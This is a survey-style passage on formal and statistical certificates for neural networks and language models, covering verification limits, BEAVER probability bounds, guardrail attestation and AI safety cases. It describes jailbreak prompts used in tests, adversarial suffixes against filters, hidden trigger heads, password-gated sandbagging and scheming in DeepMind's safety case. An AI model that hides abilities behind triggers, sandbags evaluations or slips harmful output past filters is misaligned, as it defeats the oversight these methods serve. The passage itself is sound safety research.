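For example, every six-digit number made by writing a three-digit number twice, such as 347347, is divisible by 7. There are 900 such numbers, and one could prove the claim by dividing each of them by 7. A shorter proof uses the fact that writing a three-digit number twice multiplies it by 1001, which is 7 × 11 × 13. Both proofs are correct, but the 900 divisions make the result look like a coincidence. The factorization shows why there can be no exceptions, and also that these numbers are all divisible by 11 and 13.

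Lange argues that a proof's explanatory power does not come from information about the theorem's grounds, which is what philosophers call the facts that make it true. For example, the 900 divisions cover every instance of the claim but explain less than the factorization.

The proof tree for the running example has a coincidence of the same kind. It treats x1 ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ 0 separately, and both calculations end at exactly −0.5. A reader who knows that the first two units compute the absolute value of x1 would expect the results to match, because the two cases are mirror images. A tree with thousands of leaves may contain many such regularities, but the format has no way to record them.

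### Scoring a proof tree, a core and an interpolant

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a more systematic way to compare explanations. They collect qualities that philosophers of science value and define each one mathematically where they can. They consider three the most important for choosing between explanations:

- **Simplicity:** the explanation is short, or a short program can generate it.
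- **Fruitfulness:** it predicts observations that were not available when someone devised it.
- **Being hard to vary:** nobody can change its details without making it worse.

Their example of the last quality comes from the physicist David Deutsch. A Greek myth attributes winter to the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter is away. One could replace the characters and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to replace, because each detail is needed to predict the seasons. Formally, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases this quantity:

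hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is the complexity of E.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't score certificates of impossibility, but they do score a complete record of a network's computation on one input, which amounts to a proof that the network gives a particular output. They judge it accurate and valid but not good, since it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. A long proof tree has much the same faults. Applying the three main qualities to the certificates described earlier gives roughly this picture:

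| Quality | Long proof tree | Minimal core | Interpolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Poor: about 13,000 leaves on average for the aircraft networks | Good: at most ten input limits for those networks | Mixed: about four terms for heart-attack risk after reduction, about 209 for digits |
| Fruitfulness | Poor for a human reader | Good: shows which limits one can drop | Good: gives a rule for new inputs |
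| Hard to vary | Poor: another order of splits gives another tree | Partly: every member is needed, but the numbers can change | Partly: other formulas may work as well |

Every constraint in a minimal core is necessary, but the constraints' exact numbers may not be. In the running example, the ban still holds if the limits on x1 widen from ±1 to ±1.4, because the output can't reach 1.5.

The interpolant from the three-input classifier, x1 + x3 ≥ 4, is also stricter than it needs to be. Class 2 does best when x2 is 4, and even then it can't win if x1 + x3 is greater than 3.2. A rule using 3.2 covers more inputs, but the reason it holds is more complicated. The original rule keeps the second hidden unit off, while the wider rule may leave it on, so one has to compare its effect with that of the first unit. The more general rule is not always the better explanation.

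Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a valid explanation to trace a causal chain, step by step, through the model's real parts. Cores made of input limits fail this requirement because they leave out the hidden units, as do interpolants over input features. The strawberry explanation would fail too, so anyone who accepts Lange's examples has reason not to apply the requirement to every explanation, though it suits mechanistic interpretability, for which the framework was designed. The statement that two units compute an absolute value meets the requirement and also explains in Lange's sense, because it describes a mechanism and shows why the output is impossible.

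### Testing an explanation

We can test a negative explanation without first defining explanation. A good one should hold beyond the cases that produced it, show what would make it fail, and let a reader predict the answer in cases they haven't seen.

Asking what would break an explanation has support in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers now hold that an explanation has to show how the result would differ if the facts were different. The Königsberg explanation shows that removing any one bridge would leave exactly two landmasses with an odd number of bridges, which would make the walk possible. But an explanation can pass this test and still run in the wrong direction. If someone could not arrange their stamps in a 9-by-9 square, they would not have 81 stamps, but being able to arrange them that way doesn't explain why they have 81.

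For the running example, a few questions separate the kinds of explanation. The first column of answers assumes that the reader has only the Integrated Gradients scores at (0.5, 0.8) and the output at the baseline. The last assumes that they know the network outputs the absolute value of x1 minus ReLU(x2):

| Question | Integrated Gradients | Minimal core | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output at (0.5, 0.8)? | −0.3 | Below 1.5 | −0.3 |
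| Does the ban hold if x2 can be 10? | Can't tell | Yes | Yes |
| Does it hold if x1 can be 1.4? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes |
| Does it hold if x1 can be 2? | Can't tell | Can't tell | No: x1 = 2 and x2 = 0 give 2 |
| Does it hold if the third unit's effect doubles? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes |

The core shows that some upper limit on x1 is necessary but not how high that limit could be, so it doesn't settle the case x1 = 2. A core that split the third unit into separate inequalities would also be enough to answer the last question.

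Researchers could put the same questions to three groups of human readers, giving one group the attribution scores, another the core and the third the mechanism, and then measure how many predictions each group gets right and how long it takes. The questions should include some where the ban fails, or readers could score well by always answering that it holds. Asking readers whether they found the explanation satisfying would be a poor substitute because, as Fel and colleagues warn, an explanation can make sense to people without reflecting what the model does.

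## Certificates for language models

The running example has two inputs and three units, whereas a frontier language model has billions of parameters, accepts any text and generates long replies. Nobody has published a proof that such a model cannot produce a harmful response. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which presents a method for bounding attention, lists what researchers certify at this scale instead: programs wrapped around the model, distributions of prompts, tests, and records of individual runs.

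### Why exact proofs don't reach large models

Bound propagation needs much more memory than running a network, because the verifier must store the coefficients of its linear bounds as well as the weights. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard tools need both to fit on one graphics processor. Verifying a test network with a single hidden layer used about 27 gigabytes of memory, although its weights took up only 4.

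Dividing both the weights and the coefficients between two processors halved the memory, but in one deeper network the bounds became looser by more than 700. Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged and saved 34% to 39% of peak memory on wide networks. But when the verifier also splits cases, the slopes for individual units take up the most memory, and this method doesn't divide them.

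Attention causes a different problem. An attention head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares its query q with the key k_j of every token it can see, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values v_j:

s_j = q·k_j / √d

a = softmax(s)

output = Σ a_j v_j

In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the keys both vary with the prompt, so computing a score means multiplying varying numbers by each other. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) names both these products and the softmax as reasons why transformers are harder to verify. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the difficulty comes from the products. A program can efficiently compute one head's exact worst case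 if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query and the keys both vary within boxes.

Bounding one operation at a time also loses precision, as it does in ReLU networks. The loss can be especially large in layer normalization, the step that rescales each token's vector, because it uses a sum of squares over all the entries. GPT-2 small has 768 entries per vector, and Ataei calculates that bounding them separately overstates this sum by a factor of 767. Ataei's method bounds each attention head as a whole, and its bounds on GPT-2 small were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from bound propagation. But bounding one head on a 13-token input took a median of 382 seconds, and the model has 144 heads.

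The prompts are a problem too, because they don't form a small continuous region. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. A verifier could enclose all their embeddings in a box, but nearly every point in the box would correspond to no text. The network might give the banned output at one of those points, and the proof would fail even if no real prompt produced that output.

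A language model runs once for each token it generates, so a proof that it cannot produce a behavior in a 500-token response must cover up to 500 runs, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before it.

### The largest proofs so far

Zhang and colleagues, who studied attention heads in GPT-2, have probably applied verification to the largest language models so far. They report an end-to-end analysis of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and know of no earlier one at that size. On GPT-2 medium (355 million), their method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the true rate may be much higher than 41.1%.

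Beyond the first layer, though, these results rely on sampled error estimates, so they aren't complete proofs. The first layer needs no such estimates, and there the team proved that two heads both keep their main target on 54 of 60 sentences when every entry of the input vectors changes by up to 0.002. This is a full proof about part of a real language model, but it covers only which tokens the two heads attend to, not what the model writes.

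The proof about averaged token vectors holds for every prompt and any model size, but real language models seem to have few tokens with such vectors, if any. The complete transformers in the 2026 competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Nobody has yet proved that a large model cannot produce a harmful output across a wide range of prompts.

Another approach is to replace the transformer with something easier to analyze. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates it with a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states and multiplies by a weight at each step. The paper then tests statistically whether the automaton is close enough to stand in for the model. The formal guarantee covers only a restricted kind of transformer.

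Chaudhary and colleagues argue that exact proof is the wrong goal for such models. With so many possible inputs, they consider some failures inevitable, so a certificate should limit how often failures happen. The weaker statements on offer are, from strongest to weakest:

| Statement | What it guarantees | Prompts covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic bound | Limits on the probability that a response fails a check | One prompt | The check is right, and users sample from the model's raw probabilities |
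| Statistical certificate | Limits on an average, at a stated confidence | A chosen distribution | The samples are independent, and real prompts follow the distribution |
| Rare-output estimate | Nothing | A chosen distribution | Failures resemble those that the search found or the fitted curve predicts |
| Heuristic argument | Nothing | A chosen distribution | Quantities are independent unless somebody knows of a connection |

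### Bounding the bad responses to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the obstacles by fixing the prompt. Its verifier bounds the total probability of all responses that pass a check, such as "contains no address from this list". The verifier runs the model normally and never has to bound the model's internal values, so it could handle models with up to 70 billion parameters.

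The verifier builds a tree of possible responses:

1. Start with an empty response.
2. Take the unfinished response with the highest probability, and run the model once to get the probability of every next token.
3. Run the check on each completed response, and add its probability to the passing or the failing total.
4. Repeat until no unfinished response has a probability above a tolerance ε, or until the budget runs out.

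The probability of passing is at least the passing total and at most 1 minus the failing total. Both limits hold whenever the program stops.

Suppose a response fails if it contains the token K. The model starts with A (probability 0.7), B (0.2) or K (0.1). After A or B, it either stops or writes K, and the probability that it stops is 0.9 after A and 0.95 after B.

| Run | Response extended | Passing total | Failing total | Bounds on passing |
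|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 0 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.90 |
| 2 | A | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| 3 | B | 0.82 | 0.18 | Exactly 0.82 |

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the probability of passing is at least 0.9, risky if it is lower, and open if the bounds don't show which. Here the second run already proves that the prompt is risky. An outsider can confirm this from the failing responses alone, which are AK and anything starting with K, by running the model on them, multiplying the token probabilities within each, and checking that the results add up to more than 0.1. A list of passing responses can prove in the same way that a prompt is safe.

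The team proved that always extending the most probable response reaches any given tolerance in the fewest possible runs. They also compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, so repeated draws add nothing. On prompts that invite toxic replies, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the runs. It took about two minutes per prompt.

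The tests used 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with an adversarial system prompt. One check looked for insecure C or C++ code, and another used a classifier to detect toxic text. Responses could be no longer than 32 tokens:

| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
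| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

These results are much better at showing that a model can misbehave than that it can't. A "safe" prompt may still lead to a failure one time in ten. A stricter threshold would require the passing responses to account for nearly all the probability. To save memory, the team set aside roughly the least likely 1% of next tokens at each step and counted them as unresolved. This is sound, but it means that a limit of one in a million can't be proved for most prompts.

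Longer responses make the problem worse. If a model assigns a probability of 90% to each token in its most likely 100-token response, the whole response has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. The tolerance in these tests was 0.001, so the program would stop long before it completed even that response and would leave most of the probability unresolved.

The guarantee also depends on how the user samples. It covers the model's raw probabilities at temperature 1, and a different temperature changes every number in the tree. It depends on the accuracy of the toxicity classifier too, because any insult the classifier misses counts toward the passing total.

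Wadhwa and colleagues also applied the method to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They sampled a chain, fixed it as part of the prompt, and bounded the probabilities of the answers that could follow. In the coding task, they looked at chains whose draft code passed the security check. Of these chains, 22% in one model and 49% in another led to answers certified as risky, a problem that someone reading only the chain would have missed.

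### Averages over many prompts

Researchers generalize about many prompts by drawing a random sample from a distribution and applying statistics. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with adversarial prompts that ask for a person's email address. A prompt counted as risky for a model if the model responded with an address from a leaked collection more than 10% of the time. For each of the five models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky.

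Showing that failures are rare takes many more samples. If each response fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 clean tests supports an upper limit of about 1% on how often the model produces the behavior. A limit of one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and no number of them brings the limit to zero.

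Chaudhary and colleagues combined both kinds of guarantee. Their system draws 50 prompts, each of which puts a random mixture of jailbreak instructions before a request for an email address. BEAVER bounds the probability that the response to each prompt leaks no address. The system averages the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, then widens the interval to allow for having seen only 50 prompts. They repeated this for ten requests:

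| Model | Average interval for not leaking | One sampled response per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 0.39 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.52 to 0.76 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

The certified lower bound on safe behavior is therefore only 0.39 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen. The much better intervals in the last column come from the models' default decoding, which can make unlikely tokens even rarer, whereas BEAVER covers the raw distribution. A developer who certifies one setting can't assume that the result holds for another.

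The two papers differ on which checks BEAVER can handle. Chaudhary and colleagues write that its bounds are sound only for checks where a failure in the first part of a response means the whole response fails. But in its current version, BEAVER can use any deterministic check on the complete response, and stops early only to save time.

A statistical certificate can also change greatly with the distribution of inputs. Chaudhary and colleagues showed simulated road scenes to Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images, and asked whether a right turn was possible. The correct answer was always yes. The certified accuracy was between 78% and 88% in clear weather, but between 3% and 10% in heavy rain. A certificate for only the clear scenes would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the failure in rain. An attacker can cause a similar change by choosing prompts that make the model fail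 instead of drawing them at random.

### Estimating what is too rare to sample

When a failure is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, researchers can still estimate its probability. One method, importance sampling, samples mainly where failures are likely and corrects for the oversampling. Suppose that ten of a million equally likely prompts cause a banned output, and a search has found a group of 1,000 prompts that contains all ten. Sampling only from this group gives a failure about 1% of the time. Since the group is a thousandth of all prompts, the estimated overall rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is correct. But if another hundred bad prompts lie outside the group, the estimate will be the same and far too low.

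Another method extrapolates from ordinary behavior. Suppose a banned token's score is on average 10 below the top score, with a standard deviation of 2. To come first, the token would have to be five standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million on a normal curve. But the curve describes only typical prompts, so it can't rule out that the model has learned to write the token after a particular password.

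A heuristic argument also uses the model's weights. It is structured like a proof, but it replaces worst-case bounds with the assumption that quantities are independent unless somebody has found a connection between them. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, have worked on making such reasoning precise. This approach could help with the accumulating errors that weaken compact proofs, because it lets researchers assume that independent errors mostly cancel.

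The running example shows how such an argument can go wrong. Suppose x1 and x2 are uniformly random between −1 and 1, and somebody treats the outputs of the three units as independent. Under that assumption, the first two units are both active a quarter of the time, and the output has about a 1.8% probability of reaching 1.5. The true probability is zero, because those two units are never active together. Adding this fact to the argument lowers the estimate to zero as well.

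Here the independence assumption made the network look more dangerous than it is, but it can also hide a danger. If two units always reach their maximum together, treating them as independent underestimates how often the total is high.

### Certificates that record measurements

A certificate may only record test results, without proving anything about unseen inputs. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) describes a system that copies transformer blocks into a simpler format and issues a certificate for each copy. The system runs the original block and the copy on a set of prompts, then records how far apart their outputs are, how many tokens match closely, and the cryptographic hashes of the files. Anyone with the files can rerun the comparison and check the numbers.

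Andric tested this on GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). In one GPT-2 test, the average error was about 0.0000002, but the test used only two prompts. A small error is also expected, because the copies in all the experiments used the original weights and differed only in the software that ran the calculation. The typical standard for larger models required a close match on 94% of tokens, so a certified copy could differ noticeably on the other 6%.

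The paper also proves a theorem, checked in Lean, that bounds the total difference between two models using the differences between their blocks. The theorem requires each block's error bound to hold for every possible input, but the certificates give only the largest error on the recorded prompts. Andric calls the certificates "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and not global guarantees.

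Such a certificate can prove that a measurement is genuine, but it can't rule out a banned output on a new prompt. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses the word differently. Its certificates include a statistical limit on a compressed model's average loss on new text, and a guarantee that certain changes to the weights leave its predictions on a declared set of inputs unchanged. A model with a low average loss can still fail disastrously in rare cases. Readers of a developer's certificate therefore need to know which claim it lets an outsider check, and for which inputs.

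### Why examples alone cannot certify a model

Even well-chosen tests may not be enough if an outsider can see only a model's answers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many examples it takes to show that a model computes exactly the intended function. The tester knows what kinds of function the model could compute, and the examples have to rule out all but the intended one.

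Certificates have been studied for simplified transformers that read n bits and answer yes or no. The number of examples needed to certify some functions grows only as a fixed power of n. But if the model might have one more attention head and six more entries in each token's vector, the number needed grows exponentially with n for every function.

The proof picks t of the input bits, which can take 2^t patterns, and constructs one impostor for each pattern. The impostor's extra head detects the pattern and forces a wrong answer on some input where it occurs, while the rest of the model works normally. Each impostor is wrong only on inputs with its own pattern. Any input has only one pattern, so testing it can expose at most one impostor, and the tester needs at least 2^t examples. That is over a million when t = 20, and every possible input when t = n.

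A tester who allows some mistakes still needs exponentially many examples if the number allowed grows only as a fixed power of n. Allowing a fixed percentage of mistakes may require fewer examples, but at 1%, the model could still be wrong on about 10^28 of all 100-bit inputs.

The theorem shows that such impostors exist but not that training produces them, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained transformers to recognize correct binary additions. Some made no errors in extensive training and validation checks but failed on a large held-out test, and different models often failed on different inputs.

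The result applies to testers who see only inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights could look for the extra head, or prove that nothing in the network responds to a trigger, which is a reason to want certificates that use the weights. Even access to the weights may not be enough, because cryptographic constructions can make hidden behavior computationally infeasible to detect.

### Certificates for single outputs and pipeline steps

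Proving something about the program around a model is often much easier than proving something about the model. For example, the decoder can set a banned token's score to minus infinity before the softmax. The token's probability is then exactly zero, so the system can't produce it, whatever the weights are. But Wadhwa and colleagues point out that when a developer releases the weights, an attacker can remove such safeguards.

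A program around the model can also block some disguised prompts. *Vertex-Softmax* mentions one such method, Erase-and-Check. Suppose a safety filter recognizes a harmful prompt, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to fool it. The program removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. One version is the original prompt, which the filter recognizes, so the program rejects the prompt whatever the attacker added. This negative explanation is easy to follow and holds for a model of any size. The method doesn't help with harmful prompts that the filter misses even without added tokens.

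Other work in 2026 attaches a certificate to each action or answer. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), the language model can only propose actions, and a small program allows an action if Lean confirms that it meets written conditions. In a test with a simulated file system, this method blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, short of the 95% target, and blocked no legitimate ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The unsafe actions that got through met every condition, so the fault was in the conditions, not the proofs. The system's log showed which conditions needed extending.

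Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a version in which the person checking the certificate doesn't have to repeat the calculation or see private data. The first step turns a policy into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the total equals the price plus tax and the currency code c is 1 or 2. The policy becomes:

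(total − price − tax)² + (c − 1)²(c − 2)² = 0

With a price of 100, tax of 20, a total of 120 and c = 1, the left side is 0, so the payment is valid. If the total were 130, the left side would be 100 and the payment would be invalid. A cryptographic proof can show that the agent's numbers satisfy the equation without revealing those numbers. Gabbay notes that this doesn't prove that the policy is the right one. For example, an invoice for goods that nobody ordered could still satisfy the equation.

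The same gap exists when the certificate concerns a safety filter. A developer may claim to filter an agent's answers without doing so. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* by running the agent and a public filter, or guardrail, inside a protected part of the processor. The hardware computes a hash of the program that contains the guardrail and signs a statement linking this hash to the user's message and the response. The user can compare the hash with that of the public code. In 210 trials, the team altered the guardrail, the signed statement or the response, and the check detected every change. Running in the protected environment made the system about a third slower.

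The signature proves that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may still be wrong. In the team's tests, the content filter recognized only 54% of unsafe items, and the signed proof would still be valid for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public code and design an agent whose harmful answers pass the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting their system as a proof of safety.

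## Using the certificate in a safety case

A certificate proves a narrow claim about a network, but a company releasing a system has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough. Engineers in other industries make such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Developers of large AI models have been interested in safety cases since about 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety policies.

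### From a broad claim to evidence

The claim at the top of a safety case is usually too vague to test or prove. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and use arguments to divide it into smaller claims, until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly.

Their template relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one for each way an attacker might use the model. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar claim that is easier to establish, so "the model is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "the model failed this set of flaw-finding exercises".

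Each of these steps needs a side-claim to justify it. A decomposition needs the claim that the parts cover everything, and a substitution needs the claim that the exercises resemble real work. A safety case should also list its defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One defeater in the template is that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose exercises the model does badly on.

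Goemans and colleagues list mathematical proofs among the possible kinds of evidence, along with test results, case studies and expert opinions. A proof can remove a substitution step from the argument, because it doesn't need the side-claim that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a safety case for a whole AI system. The developer first describes the system and where it will run, then breaks "catastrophe" down into concrete outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the server. After justifying the assumptions about the setting, the developer divides the system into subsystems and argues that none is likely to cause one of these outcomes, alone or by interacting with the others. The goal is to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated deployment window is below a threshold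 such as 0.1%.

The arguments fall into four categories:

| Category | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards |
| Control | The system could not cause the harm with the existing safeguards in place |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | Credible AI advisors judge the system to be safe |

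Clymer and colleagues list formal certification with the trustworthiness arguments. This makes sense for a proof that a network never gives a banned output on allowed inputs. An inability argument must show that the network would still avoid the output after fine-tuning (further training on new data), and such a proof doesn't show this. A decoder that sets a banned token's probability to zero supports a control argument, because the safeguard is outside the model. The averaged token vector comes closest to supporting an inability argument, because its ban survives retraining of the rest of the network, but anyone with the weights could also change the vectors.

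### Which steps rest on tests

The inability argument in *Safety Cases* depends on a red team, a group of people who look for ways to cause the harm, and on proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that stand in for the real thing. It has six premises:

| Premise | Usual support | What a certificate could do |
|---|---|---|
| The red team has found the strategies that users or the AI could use to cause the harm | Expert judgment | Nothing |
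| A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't carry out those strategies | Expert judgment and experiments | Nothing |
| The model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning | Tests | Replace the tests for one fixed set of weights, if the task is precise enough |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's abilities | Tests | Very little, since there are too many possible fine-tuned versions |
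| The model remains unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window | Forecasts and monitoring | Cover the whole window if the weights and the allowed inputs don't change |
| The red team is about as good at finding strategies as real users and the AI | Judgment | Remove the need to find the best prompts |

Clymer and colleagues expect the last premise to be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. A proof that covers all allowed prompts would help a lot, since nobody would have to guess which prompt an attacker might try. But the proof wouldn't cover attackers who improve the model with scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools or work in many steps.

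The cyber template, a more detailed example, divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer writes down specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, the model helps a technical person with no security expertise find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer starts with the easiest scenarios, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

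The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. Evaluators set the pass mark by measuring how well people at each skill level do without the model. They then run the model on the exercises, either as an independent agent or as an assistant to human participants. They also need evidence that they tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, and that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could.

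No current verifier could certify that a large model will never output the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise, even though the banned output is an exact string and so is easy to define. The model works by sending commands, reading the results and trying again, so the allowed inputs would have to include every sequence of results that the target system could return, over perhaps hundreds of runs of the model.

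Even if one could, the proof would replace only the test score at the bottom of the template. Evaluators would still have to show that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the pass mark matches an apprentice's skill, and that they haven't missed an easier scenario. They also can't test or verify a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring for these attacks, with plans to revise the safety case and take the system offline if necessary. They acknowledge that harm could outpace the monitoring, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

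A certificate could be especially useful against sandbagging. For example, a model might fail every exercise in the test but succeed when a prompt contains a certain password. A proof that covered all prompts would rule out such a password. Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning instead, since training a model on correct solutions should reveal hidden abilities. The training may fail to do so if the solutions aren't good enough, and a hostile state may have better ones. A proof about the original weights doesn't show what fine-tuning could bring out, so a developer concerned about both passwords and fine-tuning would need both kinds of evidence.

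### One fragment with a certificate

The aircraft networks are small enough to show how a certificate would fit into a real case. The claim is that the collision-avoidance software never advises "clear of conflict" for a close, fast intruder approaching almost head-on. The evidence is a checked proof for each of the 42 networks covered by the property. It supports the claim only if four side-claims hold:

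| Side-claim | Evidence for it | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the formula means the same as the claim | Independent review; a test that the input region isn't empty | The formula assumes that the highest score wins, but the lowest does |
| Coverage: the input region includes every situation the claim is meant to cover | Flight records; analysis of possible accidents | The software uses one of the three networks that the proofs leave out |
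| Checker: it accepts only valid proofs and skipped no steps | A theorem about the checker; a log of the steps | An earlier program supplied a wrong bound |
| Deployed version: the aircraft runs the network in the proof | Matching file hashes; a margin for rounding; tests of the surrounding code | Somebody stored the weights with fewer digits |

If any side-claim is wrong, the certificate no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true. Let s, c, k and d be the chances that the side-claims about specification, coverage, checker and deployed version are wrong. Then:

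P(at least one is wrong) ≤ s + c + k + d

This holds even if the mistakes are related. Suppose an engineer estimates the four chances at 2%, 5%, 0.1% and 1%. The total is at most 8.1%, and a perfect checker would reduce it only to 8%. The engineer should therefore work on coverage, perhaps by comparing the region with more flight records. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, and recommend adding probabilities in future work.

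If the engineer used tests instead of a proof, they would not need the side-claim about the checker. But they would need to establish that the model behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones, which is much harder than establishing that a short checker is correct. The side-claims about specification, coverage and the deployed version would stay almost the same. So a certificate removes one large source of doubt but leaves most of the work of writing the safety case.

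### Practice in 2026

For large models, developers still rely on tests. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one.

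In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an external review that took six reviewers about four person-months. The reviewers praised the safety case's clear structure and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found that it left basic terms unclear. It didn't define "severe harm" or state whether "the model" included tools, memory and other software. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

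The reviewers also judged how strongly the test results supported the claims by asking whether such results would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. They found the same pattern for situational awareness.

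The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that hadn't required stealth. They had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million, which is too little to meet the reviewers' definition. The CrowdStrike failure does meet it, and one counterexample is enough to challenge the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs.

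A certificate would answer some of these criticisms. The reviewers argue that black-box tests, in which evaluators can't inspect the model's inner workings, aren't enough for such a high-stakes decision. A proof that uses the weights goes beyond such tests, and whoever writes it must define the system and the harm exactly. But if the premise about stealth is false, a proof that Gemini lacks stealth would not show that it is safe.

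More broadly, Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers borrow the name "safety case" without much of the method. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and update it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. AI developers mostly argue, after training, that a model is safe because they haven't found a problem. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision.

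They also find mistakes in the argument structures. In the cyber template, for example, the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators review "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases.

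A certificate that a company produces after training is open to the same criticism, since it is evidence about a finished product. Certified training fits the older tradition better, because engineers choose from the start to build a network whose safety they can prove. Somani's approach also fits it better, because it rebuilds part of a language model in a form that a solver can verify.

The most recent proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026), concerns the people who make the decision. It argues that a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, but no longer does, because teams work under time pressure and AI can write documents that look coherent to people who don't understand them.

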